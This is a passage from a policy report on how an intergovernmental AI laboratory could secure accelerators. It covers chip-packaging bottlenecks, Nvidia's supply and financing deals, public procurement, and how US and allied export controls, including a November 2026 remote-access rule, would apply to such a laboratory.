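Other designers rely on the same packaging lines. DIGITIMES estimates that Broadcom and MediaTek, which help Google make its TPUs, will together need 393,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027. That is close to the 400,000 that Nvidia will add to its own orders that year. A laboratory that switched from Nvidia to TPUs would therefore still be waiting on TSMC. It would also still be buying from an American company, so the US government could refuse either order under its export rules.

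Networking is less of a worry because several companies sell suitable switches. But the optical parts that carry data between racks could become scarce, and Nvidia has announced multi-year agreements with the suppliers Coherent, Corning and Lumentum. Server assemblers are the easiest suppliers to replace, since Taiwanese contract manufacturers and brands such as Dell and HPE all build similar machines. They mostly wait for the same accelerators.

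### Power equipment and raw materials

For a new site, the wait for electricity may be longer than the wait for chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the August call that buyers have to secure land, power and a building shell two or three years ahead. One reason is large transformers, which American buyers commonly waited two years or more for in 2025. Gas turbines are another, and by the end of that year GE Vernova had sold most of what it could make through 2028. The main suppliers are in countries that would probably join a laboratory or at least tolerate it, so they are unlikely to refuse an order, but those with full order books would still keep the laboratory waiting.

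Chatham House considers it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, even for the United States, and thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other ingredient of AI. Energy prices depend heavily on location. *EU Plans for AI (Giga)factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025) examined the 13 sites that the EU had then chosen for its smaller "AI factories" and found that only those in Sweden and Finland would have energy prices comparable to American and Chinese ones.

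A country can refuse to export critical materials that chipmakers and their suppliers need. They use gallium in power electronics and optical parts, and rare earths in the magnets of precision machines. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States, and it suspended the ban in November 2025. A laboratory would see the effects of such a ban months later, as delayed servers or higher prices. Manufacturers can protect themselves by stockpiling the materials, but this would not help a laboratory, which has no use for raw gallium.

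### How suppliers allocate scarce accelerators

Nvidia reserves its own supplies years ahead. Its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* puts its supply commitments at $95.2 billion in January 2026. By late October 2026 they had reached $390 billion, of which $69 billion falls due by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in the following year and $118 billion later. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that the latest increase came mainly from multi-year memory purchases.

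Nvidia also pays suppliers to expand. Kress has said Nvidia could give them prepayments or other financial help, and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) describes a packaging deal with Amkor worth almost $3 billion. Another supplier, Kinsus, is to raise the capacity it reserves for Nvidia's chip substrates, the boards beneath the packaged chips, to more than 3.5 times its current level.

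The large cloud companies (hyperscalers) make similar promises to Nvidia. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is adding 2 million GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products, or 56 percent of the total. They can commit early because they already have sites, cash and paying customers, and Nvidia benefits from knowing how much to order from TSMC and SK Hynix. They have also kept the old prices for longer. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is absorbing higher costs on orders it had already accepted, with new prices to follow in fiscal 2028.

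AI developers such as OpenAI have less cash and weaker credit, so Nvidia is helping to finance them. It has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier laboratories and has recruited six investment firms, including BlackRock and KKR, to raise more than $500 billion for computing infrastructure.

The largest single arrangement is a campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will lease 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for 20 years. Nvidia guarantees the project for up to $105 billion. The guarantee takes effect building by building, starting when the first is ready to operate in Nvidia's fiscal 2029. In return, the campus will house almost only Nvidia hardware. ABC Color notes that Nvidia had paid nothing on any of its guarantees by November 2026. Nvidia expects the laboratories it supports in these ways to account for roughly a quarter of its business next year.

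Nvidia hasn't said that the companies it invests in get their chips earlier, and it has business reasons to treat all its customers decently. But its investments pay for buildings and power, and a customer with a finished building can accept chips as soon as they leave the factory. Nvidia also profits as a shareholder if OpenAI grows, and a non-profit laboratory such as EFAI can't offer it that.

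Nvidia seems eager to have governments as customers, perhaps because the hyperscalers are designing chips that compete with its own. Its data-centre sales outside the hyperscalers rose 195 percent in a year, compared with 71 percent for sales to hyperscalers. Sales for "sovereign AI", meaning national AI projects, more than tripled in the year to July 2026. Most of these sales go through regional neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs.

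### An AWS order and JUPITER's tender

JUPITER is a useful test of public buying because governments from across Europe paid for it jointly. EuroHPC chose Jülich as the site in June 2022, opened the tender in January 2023, and signed a contract with two European companies, Eviden and ParTec, in October 2023. Parts of the machine were running calculations by mid-2025, and Jülich inaugurated it in September 2025.

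JUPITER therefore took about 32 months from tender to inauguration. Nvidia had unveiled its next generation of chips, Blackwell, in March 2024 and was selling them in volume by early 2025, so JUPITER's chips were a generation old when it opened. That is acceptable for a scientific computer that will run for years, but a laboratory trying to match the frontier would start behind.

AWS announced its expansion in the quarter its deliveries began. If the GPUs arrive evenly over the two years, AWS will receive about 2,700 a day, which adds up to a shipment the size of JUPITER every nine days.

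The comparison is a little unfair to EuroHPC. AWS negotiated in private before the announcement, so its true start date is unknown, and it already had data centres for the chips. JUPITER was the first European machine of its size and needed a new facility. Its tender took nine months, and building and installation took another 23, so a laboratory buying it without any procurement rules would have saved less than a third of the wait.

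Other public projects have similar timelines. Kyosovska and Renda list a 36-month schedule for Greece's AI factory and a rollout from 2025 to 2027 for Italy's, which should have more than 20,000 GPUs.

### Advance purchase commitments

An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a stated quantity of goods that have not yet been made. The buyer accepts the risk that it will no longer want the goods, and the manufacturer can invest in capacity knowing it will be paid.

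Governments know advance commitments mostly from vaccines. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers later supplied them on a large scale. Companies had hesitated because they doubted that poor countries could pay, and the commitment removed that doubt. COVAX, the pooled buyer of COVID-19 vaccines, also made advance commitments, but richer governments had signed and paid earlier.

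Accelerators are closer to the COVID-19 case. Nvidia is confident it can sell next year's chips, so a promise to buy them offers it little. The laboratory would mainly be reserving a share of existing output, which requires signing early and preferably paying a deposit.

According to Nvidia, the Ohio campus will hold about 1.5 million GPUs in 4.25 gigawatts, and the company earns around $40 billion from each gigawatt of its newest systems. At that rate, an order for 400,000 GPUs would cost roughly $45 billion. A deposit of a fifth would be $9 billion, close to the €10 billion in public money that the EU hopes to find for all its gigafactories. Huang's figure of $60 billion a gigawatt, which includes the rest of the data centre, implies a total of $68 billion. The laboratory could order fewer GPUs, because the newest ones do more work than those the Centre for Future Generations assumed.

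A commitment might achieve more further up the chain, where the sums are smaller. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make the silicon layer that connects the chips in TSMC's packages, under a five-year contract worth $2 billion. The Amkor deal is of similar size. A group of governments could afford to finance a packaging line or a substrate factory on condition that the chip designer using it served their laboratory first. Like the vaccine commitment of 2009, this would pay for extra output instead of competing for existing supply. No government seems to have tried this with AI chips, and the condition would be hard to enforce, since the finished accelerator also needs memory and wafers from elsewhere. New output would also take time. GlobalFoundries does not expect to increase its production until the first half of 2028.

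### Guaranteed demand over several chip generations

A laboratory could also promise to keep buying. OpenAI has committed to deploying Nvidia's hardware through 2030, and Nvidia expects the Ohio site to be upgraded several times during its 20-year lease. A supplier with such a promise can plan its own purchases around the customer.

States could be well placed to provide land and power, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes as scarce. Governments control planning permission, grid connections and often land itself. In November, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that land, power and buildings would be a priority when the company considered future financing deals. Nvidia now puts up guarantees for sites with power already connected, which a government could offer the laboratory directly. A laboratory with treaty-backed funding could also be a safer debtor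 than a young AI company. Nvidia says it has given some customers with investment-grade credit ratings longer to pay for large orders.

A ten-year promise to Nvidia would tie the laboratory to one supplier for longer than most public budgets last. Kyosovska and Renda warn against relying solely or mostly on Nvidia for Europe's AI factories, and recommend that the EU buy from several sources and favour open-source architectures. The laboratory could limit this dependence by committing to an amount of computing or spending, with a right to move part of it to another supplier in each generation of chips, though Nvidia would presumably value that promise less.

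### Joint orders

Public buyers weaken their position by ordering separately. Each EU gigafactory would buy about 100,000 GPUs, or 5 percent of the AWS order. All seven together would buy 700,000, which is what AWS will receive in eight or nine months. A single contract for all seven would give suppliers more reason to accommodate Europe. The seven groups of bidders would have to agree on the same hardware, a delivery schedule and which site gets the first shipment. They compete with each other under the tender, so a joint contract would need a different tender design.

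A joint order with a company is easier and has been tried more often. A neocloud already has a relationship with Nvidia, and often has a site, but it lacks the long-term tenant that lenders usually require before they finance a data centre. Nvidia now meets this need by guaranteeing minimum revenue on part of a building's capacity, in exchange for a share of the rent above that minimum. These agreements total $32 billion. An international laboratory could be the tenant instead, and let the neocloud order the chips.

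Renting from neoclouds seems to be a workable way to get chips. Nvidia expects its neocloud partners to grow from about 3 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2026. That increase of about 5 gigawatts is roughly what Leicht's whole laboratory would need. The laboratory would have to pay the neocloud's margin and accept the risks of being a tenant, including that the neocloud fails or finds a better customer. A contract that lets the laboratory buy the machines if the neocloud defaults would reduce the risk from a failure, but would not protect against an export ban.

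### A delegated buyer

Members could also authorise one small team to buy for all of them, outside their ordinary procurement rules. CERN, as an international organisation, has its own purchasing rules. In 2020 Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, a small team with outside experts, ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. It could accept wasting some of the money, which is very difficult for an ordinary purchasing office.

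Buying quickly under such arrangements can waste money. In the same year, British officials also bought protective equipment under emergency rules, and the government later wrote off billions of pounds on stock that was unusable or had cost far too much. A laboratory's buyer would need a spending limit and an audit after the fact, and members who expect contracts for their own companies might still object. On JUPITER's timetable, faster buying would save a few months out of 32. Those months matter more in a shortage, because signing early can secure an earlier delivery slot as well as an earlier start.

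The team would probably save more time by ordering chips while the site was still under construction and by changing the contract terms. SiliconANGLE advises companies to ask for multi-year allocations, named quantities and fallbacks, such as Blackwell chips if the newer Vera Rubin systems are late. A public tender could include all of these. For example, EuroHPC could invite bids for a fixed amount of computing by a fixed date, with penalties for delay, and let the bidder choose the chip generation. Bidders would charge for taking on the risk of delay, especially while Nvidia expects to be short of supply until 2028.

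## Would export-control law let it receive the chips?

At the end of 2026, Nvidia can ship accelerators to a data centre in Germany or Japan without a US licence, as long as it has no reason to think that Chinese companies will use much of the computing power. So a laboratory that did not include the United States could legally get its chips if it built on allied territory and kept large Chinese users out. But the US government can change these rules without a vote in Congress, and it has rewritten them several times since 2022.

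### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, the regulations cover goods of US origin, anything exported from the United States, foreign products with at least 25 percent US content, and certain foreign products made with US technology or equipment. The foreign direct product rule covers that last group.

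Engineers design an Nvidia GPU bound for a German supercomputer in California, using American software. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, partly on American machines, and a Taiwanese company builds it into a server and ships it to Germany. The GPU never enters the United States, but the regulations cover it because of the design, the software and the machines. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that this kind of jurisdiction can cover a product with no American parts. Having a European company build the server wouldn't change this, because a controlled chip stays under the regulations after a foreign company builds it into a board or server, according to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026).

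Many items under the regulations need no licence. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS classifies AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the main threshold as 4,800, with a lower one of 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area. Every chip a laboratory would want for frontier training is well above both thresholds.

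### From the 2022 controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS imposed the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. A year later, it extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries in all, including Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, partly to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining the chips through third countries. It also began to consider company ownership. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes a worldwide licence requirement for any company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. The US lists those countries in Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran.

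The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have rationed chips across most of the world. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to the Allied Powers' rationing system in the First World War. The United States and its closest allies would have had almost unrestricted access, while arms-embargoed countries would have had none. Every other country would have had a national cap equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, unless an operator won special approval from the Commerce Department.

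Poland and Luxembourg, two of the seven EFAI states, were in the capped group. The cap would have allowed Poland about 22,000 GB200-type GPUs, but the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would need 400,000. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculate that an approved operator could have bought more than six times its country's cap, but that would still have been too few. The laboratory could have built in France or Germany instead, but the rule shows that Washington was willing to treat members of the EU's single market differently.

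Ownership mattered under this rule too. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, which would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. This removed the national caps and a separate licence requirement for exporting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced models.

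### The rule of November 2026

After the 2023 controls, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but it seemed free to rent them in another country. The rental business grew quickly in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

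The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this route. BIS released it on 16 November as an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives, or will give, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips involved. The rule also applies if only the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

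Several provisions would matter a great deal to an international laboratory.

BIS counts linked data centres together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as sites joined by a physical or digital network so that they work as a single pool. A laboratory with campuses in five countries would therefore have one total, at least if it connected them for training. The national computing centres that contribute machines would have to tell each other about their Chinese customers.

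The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight quote its preamble, which covers a customer outside the D:5 countries that trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. A laboratory could therefore need a licence for its chips because of who receives the finished model, even if no Chinese engineer logs in to its machines.

Suppliers also have to check their customers' customers. They should obtain the data centre's own screening records, including checks on whether anyone in a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a user. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. "Knowledge" in these regulations already includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, so Nvidia could not protect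 itself by not asking questions.

These duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts providing that much computing to a D:5 company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its authorisation, even though the chips haven't moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies to whoever has the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. Data centres that were already providing such access have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

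The one exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank products in an online shop. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this exclusion does not cover any system that generates text, images or software, so it would not help an AI laboratory.

### How much Chinese use is too much?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 12 million TPP is about 758 H100s, or roughly 0.75 percent of the total in a laboratory with 100,000 H100s.

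The threshold becomes an even smaller share with newer chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works it out for several products:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

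The Centre for Future Generations' plan calls for 400,000 GPUs of the B200's generation. A Chinese company would exceed the threshold with fewer than 400 of them. Unless BIS raises the threshold, which is a fixed number, it will take fewer chips to exceed it each time Nvidia releases a faster one.

TPP measures capacity, regardless of hours of use. As the rule is written, a Chinese company could use 700 H100s all year without triggering a licence requirement, but using 1,000 for a weekend would trigger it. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, 757 H100s could finish a GPT-4-sized run of 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year. So the threshold allows real research, including most safety experiments on small models, but not a share in training a current frontier model.

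The threshold is harder to apply when a laboratory trains a model and then provides it to a Chinese company. If BIS counts only the chips that run the model for that company, the laboratory could serve a small customer without a licence. If it counts the chips that trained the model, any frontier model is far over the limit, and a single Chinese customer would be enough to trigger the licence requirement. If the members handled deployment, as Abecassis and colleagues propose, one member could create a licensing problem for the laboratory's next chip delivery by selling access to a Chinese manufacturer.

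Publishing the model's weights would make this worse, since the laboratory couldn't control who downloaded them. The regulations generally exempt published software, but that exemption may not help because the licence requirement here applies to the chips. A laboratory that plans to release its models openly, as some advocates of a CERN for AI would like, should get a written answer from BIS before it orders any chips.

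### A laboratory without the United States

The rule does not restrict ordinary shipments to most of the likely hosts. Katten write that projects in Europe may continue to buy and run American hardware for ordinary customers. If EFAI bought its own GPUs for a site in France, its supplier would not need a licence but would ask who would use them.

That question is easiest to answer when the laboratory owns the building and nobody else uses it. Renting is more awkward because the requirement covers all chips destined for a data centre that serves D:5 companies above the threshold, whoever the chips are for. If a neocloud rents a Chinese company 1,000 H100s housed in the same building as the laboratory's GPUs, the neocloud's supplier may need a licence for the laboratory's GPUs too. A tenant should therefore insist on a promise that the landlord will take no such customers, and on a right to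 see the records.

The supplier would also have to check the companies that take part in the laboratory's work, including who owns them. A European carmaker, for example, might look like a natural partner for research on robots or driving but have a Chinese majority owner.

A laboratory that is careful about its users can manage all of this. A greater danger is that the US government restricts the laboratory itself. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of those that always need a licence, after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS can also put an organisation on its Entity List, which would make suppliers apply for licences to sell to it. The November rule also lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of the restricted use. Congress doesn't have to approve any of these steps.

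A laboratory would have little chance of reversing such a decision in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedures for judicial review. However, the legal basis for some parts of the November rule is uncertain. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service was outside its regulations, and it later supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to obtain the authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, export-control analyst Ryan Fedasiuk says the department's lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that it didn't have this power.

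A successful challenge on this point would help a laboratory that wanted to serve Chinese users, but not one that the US government had denied chips, because the government's power to control chip shipments is well established.

### A US-led laboratory

If the machines are in the United States, nobody has exported them, and the November rule doesn't apply. The National Law Review's *Toaster* article draws this conclusion from the rule's wording, which refers throughout to foreign countries and foreign data centres. An "Intelsat for AGI" with its main campus in Texas would therefore need no chip licences, but its allied members would depend on American territory for access.

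Export-control law would treat campuses in Forethought's allied founding states, such as Japan and Germany, the same as those of a laboratory without the United States as a member. WilmerHale point out that there is no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad, so the laboratory would have to check its users even if the US government were its largest member.

The American government could write an exception for a laboratory that it belongs to, as it already does for other purposes. But BIS could withdraw the exception as easily as it granted it, and a new administration might want to. Allied members would have firmer protection if Congress guaranteed the laboratory's access to hardware by statute, or if the founding treaty obliged the United States to issue licences and Congress passed any law needed to carry that out.

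### A laboratory that includes China

Chips for a campus in China face the strictest rules. BIS reviews license applications for them with a presumption of denial, except for some lower-performance chips. To avoid that presumption, the exporter must meet several conditions under a January 2026 rule, including limits on volume.

A campus in a neutral country such as Switzerland would avoid the controls on shipments to China but not the controls on Chinese users. If OpenSeek, Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory, had a million H100 equivalents there and gave half to each side, the Chinese half would be about 660 times the threshold. BIS would review the licence application case by case, so approval is possible in principle. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) interprets "case by case" to mean that BIS will be open to issuing licences, but lists the factors BIS will consider among the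 questions that the rule leaves unresolved.

An older control might be an even bigger obstacle. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to ship chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a D:5 country. BIS now interprets this to cover chips that such an entity buys directly or indirectly, and chips for data centres where it is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the computing. BIS says the control has always had this meaning, and invites companies that broke it to disclose the violation. An equal split of the computing would stay just within the 50 percent limit. But if a Chinese developer paid for half of the machines, BIS might consider it an indirect purchaser, and its usual policy is to deny licences for sales to such companies.

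Forethought's plan allows China to join a US-led laboratory late. If it did, any foreign campus that gave Chinese companies more computing than the threshold would need authorisation for machines it had owned for years. The other members would have to get that authorisation before admitting China, or give China almost no computing.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, so its wording favours putting a joint laboratory with China there. In practice, this would offer the laboratory little protection. BIS could extend its controls, other American laws restrict technology transfers and investment involving China, and an administration that objected to a Chinese user in Geneva would be unlikely to accept one in Texas. The two governments would first need to reach a political agreement on a joint laboratory, and the licences would follow from it.

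China's reaction to the November rule suggests that agreement would be hard to keep. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the measures a violation of understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures" in response.

### Hosting it in Brazil, Singapore or the UAE

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. BIS believes chips sent there are more likely than usual to reach unauthorised users. Fedasiuk says the four Asian countries have been hubs for shipping chips to China or renting computing power to it, and suggests that Brazil may be on the list because its disclosure rules make it harder to find out who operates a company.

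| Location of the machines | Does the shipment need a licence? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Not applicable |
| Germany, Japan and similar allies | No, unless D:5 companies get too much access | Case by case |
| Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand | Yes, except for recipients with US headquarters or a US parent | Case by case |
| UAE | Yes, except where the recipient and all users have prior approval | Presumption of approval |
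| Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| China | Yes | Presumption of denial, except for some weaker chips |

Singapore would therefore face a less favourable standard of review than Saudi Arabia. For Singapore and the other four new countries, BIS considers American security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls, and how well its government cooperates with enforcement. A host government could improve the last two. The laboratory would still need a licence for every new generation of chips, and a single refusal could leave it with obsolete machines.

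The laboratory might avoid the licence requirement by renting from an American cloud company. The requirement for the five countries doesn't apply if the ultimate recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. A laboratory in São Paulo could perhaps rent machines that Amazon imports for its own data centre. It would then depend on an American company, which would be a drawback if it was formed to escape dependence on the United States.

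The UAE has better terms, thanks to a separate BIS rule from July 2026. Most shipments still need a licence, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that BIS presumes it will approve them. No licence is needed if BIS has already approved the recipient and all users by name. That exemption would suit one company with a few known customers, but an international laboratory would need approval for every member's researchers and for each new partner. The approvals also don't override the limits on access for D:5 companies.

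These licence requirements depend on where the chips go, not on which countries are members. Brazil could join a laboratory whose machines were in Germany, and Brazilian scientists could use them over the internet. If the laboratory later moved older machines to São Paulo to save money, the transfer would be a re-export and would need a licence. Several countries could therefore pay for a single campus somewhere with easier access to chips, though their governments would have less to show voters.

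### Is an intergovernmental laboratory a "company"?

BIS wrote the November rule for cloud providers and their commercial customers. A treaty organisation with member states fits it poorly.

The rule's summary refers to "companies" headquartered in D:5 countries, but the explanation that follows describes the same test as covering "an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. A Chinese university or government institute is clearly an entity but probably not a company. The regulations' definition of a "foreign person" explicitly names international organisations, so a lawyer could argue that BIS would have named them in this rule too if it wanted to include them. That argument would be a weak basis for a purchase worth billions, and Nvidia's lawyers would probably assume the broader meaning.

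Even if an international laboratory counts as a company, it isn't obvious whose headquarters matters. CERN is headquartered in Switzerland, and its member states are not shareholders, so it has no parent company in the ordinary sense. A laboratory on that model with China as one of 20 members would presumably count as Swiss. If the founders chose a commercial structure, with shares in proportion to contributions, a Chinese majority shareholder would make the laboratory Chinese under the ultimate-parent test.

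Between these extremes, suppliers would have to consider control as well as ownership. Holland & Knight says the guidance on customer checks appears to broaden the definition of an ultimate parent to include control. If China could veto the laboratory's budget or research programme, a cautious supplier might treat the laboratory as Chinese-controlled. Giving China weaker voting rights would reduce that risk, but it would also give China less reason to join.

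The same care applies to the smaller D:5 countries, which a laboratory with broad international membership might well want to include. Katten lists 24, including Iraq, Lebanon, Cambodia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The list also changes. Mondaq's 2023 version included Cyprus, an EU member, but Katten's does not.

### Foreign staff

A Chinese citizen whom the laboratory employs directly would probably not count towards the 12 million TPP, because a scientist is not a company. A researcher on loan from a Chinese developer is a much harder case, because the supplier could reasonably suspect that the work was for the developer.

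Other rules apply to what staff may learn. If someone in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national who isn't a permanent resident, BIS treats this as a "deemed export" to the foreign national's country. SEMI (2026), the semiconductor industry association, warns in its training materials that this can happen through emails, webinars or a factory tour where visitors can see the equipment. Similar rules for "deemed re-exports" apply when someone abroad discloses American technology to a national of a third country.

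Most AI researchers use accelerators without seeing the confidential technology in them, and published manuals are not restricted. But the laboratory's hardware engineers might get unpublished designs or source code from Nvidia, and the laboratory would have to limit who could read them. In a US-led laboratory with staff from dozens of countries, this could mean separate rooms, accounts and meetings. Sharing the laboratory's own models with staff is easier now that BIS has removed the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for weights.

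### Exceptions and immunities

The regulations contain a licence exception, known as GOV, for governments and certain international bodies. The bodies it names include the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and it also covers exports that support the International Space Station. An AI laboratory is not on the list, so BIS would have to add it. The November data-centre control allows no licence exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise, so an amendment would have to address that separately.

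The International Space Station may be the most useful precedent. Russia was a partner, and the station needed equipment to cross borders routinely, so the United States wrote an export-control exception for it. But the United States was already committed to building the station and knew what the equipment was for. An exception would be much harder to get for a laboratory that the United States had declined to join.

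International organisations usually have privileges and immunities in their host countries, which can protect them from lawsuits, taxes and searches. These would not secure a supply of chips, because export law mainly regulates the seller. The United States could still forbid Nvidia to ship chips to a laboratory that is immune from suit in Geneva.

Immunity could even make it harder for the laboratory to obtain chips. Treaty organisations usually have inviolable archives, so no government can inspect their records without consent. If the laboratory relied on this to withhold information about its users, its supplier would have to presume that the chips were for a prohibited use. The founding agreement should therefore let the laboratory share screening records with suppliers while keeping its research confidential. Members might resist this because BIS can ask the suppliers for those records.

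### Controls in allied countries

The Netherlands controls lithography machines under its own law and under the EU's common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. It has never licensed EUV machines for China, and since 2023 it has also required licences for ASML's more advanced older machines. Japan introduced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in the same year. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes part of the 2023 US rules as an apparent attempt to match the Japanese and Dutch controls.

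These controls cover chipmaking machines, so they would rarely affect a laboratory that buys finished servers. They would matter if its members decided to build their own foundry, especially in a country outside the usual group of allies. A Dutch or Japanese refusal to license the machines' export would then be a direct obstacle.

Taiwan has more say over the chips themselves, since it requires permits to export strategic high-tech goods. In June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. That September, it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its representative office there, but suspended the limits within days. The amounts were small, but Taiwan had shown that it might use chips in a diplomatic dispute. A laboratory with China as a member could easily cause one, for instance by refusing to let Taiwan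 join. South Korea has its own licensing system for strategic goods, which could affect direct shipments of memory.

EU countries share a list of controlled goods, but national governments issue the licences. Companies can move most of those goods freely between member states, so a laboratory with campuses in France and Finland would rarely need permission under EU law to move its machines between them. A general authorisation covers exports of most items to nine trusted partners, including Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. South Korea and Singapore are not among the nine, so a transfer to a campus there could take longer.

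A European export licence doesn't replace an American one. If the laboratory sent Nvidia servers from Finland to Singapore, it would have to comply with both European and American rules, and either side's authorities could stop the shipment. Members can simplify their own rules by treaty but can't waive the American ones.

### American export promotion and priority for American buyers

The US government restricts some exports but is trying to increase others. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports programme. Through it, the government invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and promises to support the packages it chooses, including with loans and guarantees.

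A laboratory could benefit from the programme if a package included the hardware it wanted. But the programme exists to get other countries to adopt American AI as a whole, and a laboratory that planned to train its own models would want the chips without the models. The order also requires every package to comply with export controls, so taking part would not remove the need for a licence.

The programme does give a laboratory an argument for receiving the chips. In its press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes". An allied laboratory that buys hundreds of thousands of American GPUs is a very large customer, and officials who cared mainly about sales might want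 to keep it. Those who cared mainly about keeping the American lead in models would have reason to object.

Some members of Congress want to give American buyers priority for chips. The best-known bill, the GAIN AI Act, would require chip companies to offer chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Senate attached it to the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final text that December. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

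BIS has adopted a similar idea for sales to China. Its January 2026 rule, in the Federal Register, ties approval to several conditions that protect American buyers. Exports must not divert foundry capacity from chips for users in the United States, and a company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia sold those customers 600,000 of an eligible chip, it could ship at most 300,000 to China and Macau. A campus in China would have to share those 300,000 chips with every Chinese cloud company.

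Neither the bill nor the January rule would put a laboratory in Germany behind American customers, because both apply only to sales to arms-embargoed countries. If Congress extended the same priority to all exports, American customers could take everything Nvidia makes, since the company expects to be short of supply until at least January 2028. An allied laboratory could then have every necessary permission and still receive no chips.

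## What could suppliers still control after delivery?

Even after the laboratory has its licences and its machines are running in Germany, it would still need software fixes, repairs and newer chips from its suppliers. Going without a security patch might cause problems within days, but it could take a year for the lack of newer chips to matter.

### What a running cluster needs from outside

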